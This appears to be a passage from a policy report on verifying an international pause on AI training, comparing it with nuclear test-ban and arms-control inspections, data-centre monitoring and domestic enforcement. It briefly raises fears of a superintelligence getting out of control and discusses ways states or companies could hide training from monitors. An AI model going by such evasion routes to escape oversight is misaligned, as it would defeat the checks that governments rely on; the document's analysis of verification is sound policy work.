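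A secret AI research group could be far smaller. It would need some talented people and a modest cluster, and might never build anything a satellite could photograph. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, suggests interviewing researchers regularly. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres is unlikely to open a classified research programme to them.

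The comparison with biology is limited, however, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable new training methods help mainly in large runs. A small laboratory can find out whether a pathogen is deadly, but a small cluster often couldn't show whether a new training method is worth using. Controls on chips would then slow the research as well as the training.

AI that does research itself would remove much of this protection. Barnett warns that such models could improve algorithms quickly through inference alone, which a pause permits, and verifiers would learn little about it from interviewing human researchers. Epoch AI has found early signs of this shift at OpenAI. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year before. Once models can do the research, a verifier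 has to find out what the permitted inference is for, which most methods for checking data centres are designed not to reveal.

### Is the nuclear analogy worth keeping?

Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear controls. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that these controls work as an export cartel, which needs an input that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description, but the article contends that chips fit it badly because smugglers already move them in bulk and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. It also argues that a state either has the bomb or does not, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees, so there is no obvious place to set a limit.

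Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, both nuclear policy specialists, questioned the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes their point that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful, improvable capability to the general public. In a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda add that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. But Panda and McKeon identify verification as one area where the analogy helps. They complain that AI writers fail to distinguish between two tasks. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear industry stays civilian, while arms-control verification lets rival states check each other. Verifying a pause between the United States and China would be the second task, and domestic regulators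 would do something like the first.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that most uses of the analogy do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Researchers can take concepts from it for describing a rivalry and learn from approaches that failed. On this view, learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

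The more practical defence, which Barnett stresses, is that chip production and most of the world's AI computing power are still concentrated in relatively few places. Smuggling weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it, because the smuggled chips have so far come from a supply that governments can still trace at its source. The critics may well be right that the concentration is temporary. That would be a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it matters for a pause of a few years only if new chip factories appear within those years. Barnett would use export controls on chipmaking equipment to make that less likely.

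Daley accepts the comparison between a training pause and arms control when it comes to verification methods, but doubts that the strategic incentives are similar. Some nuclear agreements rested on a rough balance in which each side could destroy the other, so neither gave up a chance of victory by signing. A country that believes a large enough lead in AI would last has no comparable reason to stop training or let inspectors in.

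## How much certainty is enough, and what it costs in secrets

Engineers can estimate the chance of missing a violation, but governments that want a pause still have to decide how high a chance they will accept. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter both countries from cheating, but not if they had had more to gain from it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same kind of decision in the early 1960s, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests.

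### Three inspections or seven

Seismologists at the time often could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some tremors. In February 1963 William Foster, head of the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union. He thought intelligence might explain up to half of them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963).

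The two governments had disagreed for years about the number of visits. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union later withdrew its offer. In December 1962 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* adds that the conversations took place without an interpreter. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that eight to ten was already far below the earlier American demand for 12 to 20. In February the United States came down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

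To estimate roughly how much the extra four visits would help, suppose that intelligence cannot explain 25 tremors a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit to the site of a real test always finds it. If one of the 25 is a secret test, three visits have a 12 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 28 per cent chance. If five are secret tests, the chance of finding at least one is 50 per cent with three visits and 84 per cent with seven.

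Those figures don't show how many inspections are enough. Foster would have settled for six, because he thought the Soviet Union could probably hide one test, or maybe a few, but not a useful series. At a White House meeting on 18 February, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought that six, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed. In a paper attached to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), he argued that the Soviet Union could spread a series of tests over several places, escape detection and still improve its weapons. Khrushchev regarded any more than three inspections as spying.

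On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections (U.S. State Department, *Editorial Note*). Within weeks the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*), and the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground until the early 1990s. The obstacles to a full ban had included the gap between three and seven inspections, as well as disagreements about how inspections would work and how many automatic seismic stations to install.

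Governments have also changed their standard of proof for political reasons. In the 1970s the United States asked for "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which gave more weight to on-site inspection. It decided that two treaties from the 1970s fell short (Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*), although the monitoring instruments had not got any worse. Van Der Vink and Paine (*The politics of verification*, 1993) accuse opponents of a test ban of exaggerating the uncertainty in seismic monitoring to delay the ban. They clearly favoured a ban themselves, and McCone's case shows that people could also have honest doubts.

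A comparison of 31 arms-control agreements supports the view that politics matters more to verification than the danger of the weapon does. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored each agreement's verification from 0 to 100. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, scored highest, at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the researchers attribute to the politics of each negotiation. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Many of the strongest systems came from deals between the United States and the Soviet Union, where both sides had equal reason to insist on inspections.

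### When no level of access works

Khrushchev's fear of spies is an example of a general problem, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* with two states, one of which could arm in secret. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. But if monitoring reveals too much, the other state would do better to attack or build up its own weapons than to keep the agreement.

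Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future benefits, secret arming does not pay if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c.

Here p is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that monitors notice a round that has failed. S is what the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the cheat's gain from having the new weapon rather than being caught, and c is the cost of trying. If a round succeeds, the other side learns of it at once and the reward ends.

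With invented values of 0.1 for p, 10 for S, 1 for c and 40 for G, the detection probability d has to be at least 22 per cent. Raising G to 70 raises that minimum to 56 per cent. If any access good enough to catch more than half of all violations would also expose the inspected state to attack, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second, because no level of access would satisfy both sides.

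In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They could add inspectors until any cheating was sure to be noticed. A state that cheated would then gain no more than it would by arming without an agreement, while keeping the agreement would spare both states the cost of an arms race. Uncertainty about compliance therefore prevents an agreement only when removing it would expose other secrets.

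Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq before the 2003 war. To confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to fear the inspectors whether or not he was hiding weapons, but senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that he was.

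Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the years of shipyard work that went into each one. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain, for one, resisted the inspections those limits would have required, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes reconcile inspection with secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but later concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It then proposed access to just one missile plant, with a sensor to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of any other missile. Soviet leaders decided that inspections might embarrass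 their armed forces but would hardly weaken them. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ widely in period, weapons and the states involved. They think earlier writers gave domestic politics too much weight. The 1963 talks fit both explanations, because Khrushchev feared espionage and Kennedy had to get a treaty through the Senate.

### The secrets in a data centre

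The trade-off is mild for a data centre that is switched off. Satellites can see whether it is giving off heat, and a visitor who counts idle chips learns little about any model. At a working data centre, Daley notes, the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. A verifier could learn much more than whether anyone was training a model:

| What the verifier gets | How it helps to verify a pause | What else it may reveal |
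|---|---|---|
| A list of chips and their locations | Limits how much training is possible | What to bomb or hack in a war |
| Power readings | Show when chips are busy | Breakdowns and spare capacity |
| Network traffic records | Help separate training from inference | How a company organises its work |
| Interviews with engineers | Test the owner's account | Who the key people are, and their methods |

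The temptation to cheat may also be high. If a country expects a lead in AI to be decisive, G is large, and its rival will want a high probability of detecting cheating. The rival then needs more access to the building, but the military and commercial secrets inside limit how much the host can safely allow.

A host could move its secret work into separate buildings closed to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman note a similar arrangement in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept, and that imperfect monitoring may be enough to support a deal. In a training pause, the exempt buildings would have to hold little computing power, because a military data centre with 10,000 H100s could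 perform 10^25 FLOP in a month at 40 per cent utilization, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

Legitimate secrets also make it harder to interpret a state's refusal to be inspected. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is training in secret. It expects a violator to refuse inspection 90 per cent of the time, and an innocent state to refuse 60 per cent of the time to protect its secrets. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the probability of a violation only to 27 per cent. If the inspection threatened no legitimate secrets, so that an innocent state would refuse only 5 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise it to 82 per cent. Inspection methods that protect secrets are therefore valuable even when a state refuses them, because the refusal is stronger evidence of a violation.

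### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Cryptography seems to offer a way around the trade-off between certainty and secrecy. Lawfare, a law and security publication, has argued that privacy-preserving computation could let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. Daley accepts that new technology can let states verify more while intruding less, but thinks this account is incomplete.

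Daley worries that an analyst can use AI to draw conclusions from data that look harmless. A series of summary reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power records, the reports might even show when its next model is due. The inspected state also has to allow for better software in future, because its rival can store the data and analyse them again in five years.

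Daley describes a loop that could follow from this:

1. A state that fears such analysis hands over less data.
2. With less data, its rival is less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use the doubt to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification means more access, which increases the original fear.

A more powerful monitoring system can therefore make agreement harder. Daley proposes "filterability", or designing the system so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else. The inspected state would also be able to check what the other side had collected, kept and passed on. Before a method was adopted, experts would test how much information it leaked with repeated use or when its results were combined with other data. Daley would also have an independent panel test claims about possible evasion under conditions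 agreed in advance, so that critics couldn't block an agreement just by imagining a new way to cheat.

The argument is plausible, but Daley has no measurements of how much such data would reveal. The missile-plant sensor is a partial counterexample, because better equipment made agreement easier by giving inspectors a narrower answer. Among the inference-only methods, comparing hashes reveals little, but a detailed power record could contain information that nobody yet knows how to extract. Daley admits that some leakage is unavoidable, that filterability would only slow the loop, and that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile government.

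### The case against demanding too much

Panda and McKeon put more emphasis on the danger of worst-case thinking. The higher the stakes, the harder it is for a government to disregard the worst scenario. They point out that fear of a Soviet first strike never entirely left American planning. The comparable fears in AI are that a superintelligence gets out of control or that a rival builds one first. Someone who starts from those fears can find a flaw in any verification system. Panda and McKeon also think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although the available technology set limits too.

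The nuclear record gives some support for accepting less than certainty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the verification of three kinds of treaty, which are those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian forces, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure and detected the few serious violations that are known. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, as the IAEA's did in Iraq before 1991.

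This record is encouraging but thin. A system that caught only 70 per cent of violations would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching three in a row, and nobody can count the violations that went unnoticed. States also had months or years to respond to most nuclear violations, while a hidden training run might take days.

Baker's more useful finding for a pause is that all the strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more to both. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments could quickly extend, while developing secure ways to inspect chips. Baker expects that, with these preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. That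 conclusion applies to training on thousands of specialised chips and would not extend to small fine-tuning runs.

### Measuring together before agreeing

Rival governments have sometimes tested verification methods together before they could agree on a treaty. In 1976 countries at the disarmament talks in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how a worldwide seismic network could monitor a test ban. The group rehearsed exchanging data in 1984 and 1991, and when formal negotiations on the CTBT began in 1994, diplomats could draw on nearly two decades of work. The group began a larger trial in 1995. Daley cites the group's work as a precedent for testing before political agreement, but adds that AI can't wait two decades.

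The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 settled a narrower question. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had been larger. Part of the problem was geology. Seismic waves lose less energy in the old, cold rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk than under Nevada, so a Soviet test registered a higher magnitude than an American one of the same yield. By the standard hard-rock formula, an error of 0.3 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of

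10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 375.

To get a better measurement, each country let the other's scientists set up equipment at its test site to measure a nuclear explosion. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb, measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, and calculated the yield from that speed. Each side could then compare this figure with its estimate from distant seismic stations. Van Der Vink and Paine write that the wider negotiations changed attitudes about Soviet compliance and produced new verification procedures. The 1974 treaty took effect in December 1990.

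The AI experiments of 2026 are at a much earlier stage. Small teams took measurements on a few chips at a time or built prototypes, with no rival government checking the results. A test closer to the 1988 experiment would have a host run training for some hours and inference for others at a real data centre, while both sides recorded power and traffic with their own instruments. Neither side would have to use a secret model. The test would provide the measurements that Kimpson and colleagues lack and show each side what the other could learn.

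Australia could be a place to test monitoring. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) calls on the Australian government to support voluntary pilots in some of the country's 160 data centres, and notes that 90 more are in development. Engineers could build monitoring equipment into the new centres from the start. Panda and McKeon also want the technical work to begin now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange among verification experts.

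### A company's promise at home

If a company promises its own government that it will pause, verification can rely on the law. The government can subpoena chip orders, cloud bills and internal messages, question employees under oath and protect whistleblowers. It can station evaluators in the company's offices, where they would see much more than a visiting inspector. It can also punish lies with fines large enough to deter them, which no court can impose on a great power. If a secret training run would earn $1 billion and inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of catching it, a fine above about $3.3 billion would make the run lose money on average, even if the company kept the profit.

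The trade-off over secrets is also milder, because a government seldom wants to destroy its own leading companies. An evaluator could still take a company's methods to a competitor, but confidentiality laws and limits on evaluators' later employment can reduce that risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation along these lines. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself.

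The waiting period would be hard to verify from outside, because inspectors would have to find out what the company was using its permitted inference for. Resident evaluators could check which models the company's researchers were using and read a sample of the logs. They would have a harder time detecting that a company was secretly renting chips abroad, and would need tax and banking records that only a government can demand.

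Competitors abroad may not accept a national regulator's findings. To trust an American report, a Chinese company or China's government would have to believe that American regulators would expose an American company that cheated, and that the US government was not secretly training its own model. Americans would have the same doubts about a Chinese regulator's report. Verification between rival states therefore has to work even if each assumes that the other's government is helping its companies cheat.

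A third party could in theory inspect both sides and report only whether they were complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that each side would have to trust the inspectors to report cheating and to keep spies out, and the UN inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out. The Lowy Institute proposes Australia as a contributor to such a body because it has no frontier AI companies to favour, but concedes that China is unlikely to regard a US ally as neutral.

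### Official efforts by December 2026

In early December 2026 no international agreement limited AI training, and no government appeared to have a public programme dedicated to verifying one. Official bodies have mostly worked on testing models for dangerous behaviour. Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in December 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding over four years, and Anthropic has agreed to joint safety evaluations with it. The AI Safety Institute has no explicit verification role, according to the Lowy Institute, and nothing links it to the Australian office that handles nuclear and chemical verification.

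Nuclear diplomacy offers little momentum to build on. New START has no successor, and the 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful about AI, arguing that concern about AI safety and military AI has increased interest in international cooperation. It announces a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept, though this is a university project rather than a negotiation.

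In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) says that if governments agreed to a pause now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The blogger disclaims any expertise, but this view is consistent with the fact that the tools for checking a working data centre are still prototypes. A shutdown would expose few secrets, but it would cut off the people and businesses that use AI every day. Governments would soon come under pressure to let the data centres reopen, whether or not the monitoring tools were ready.
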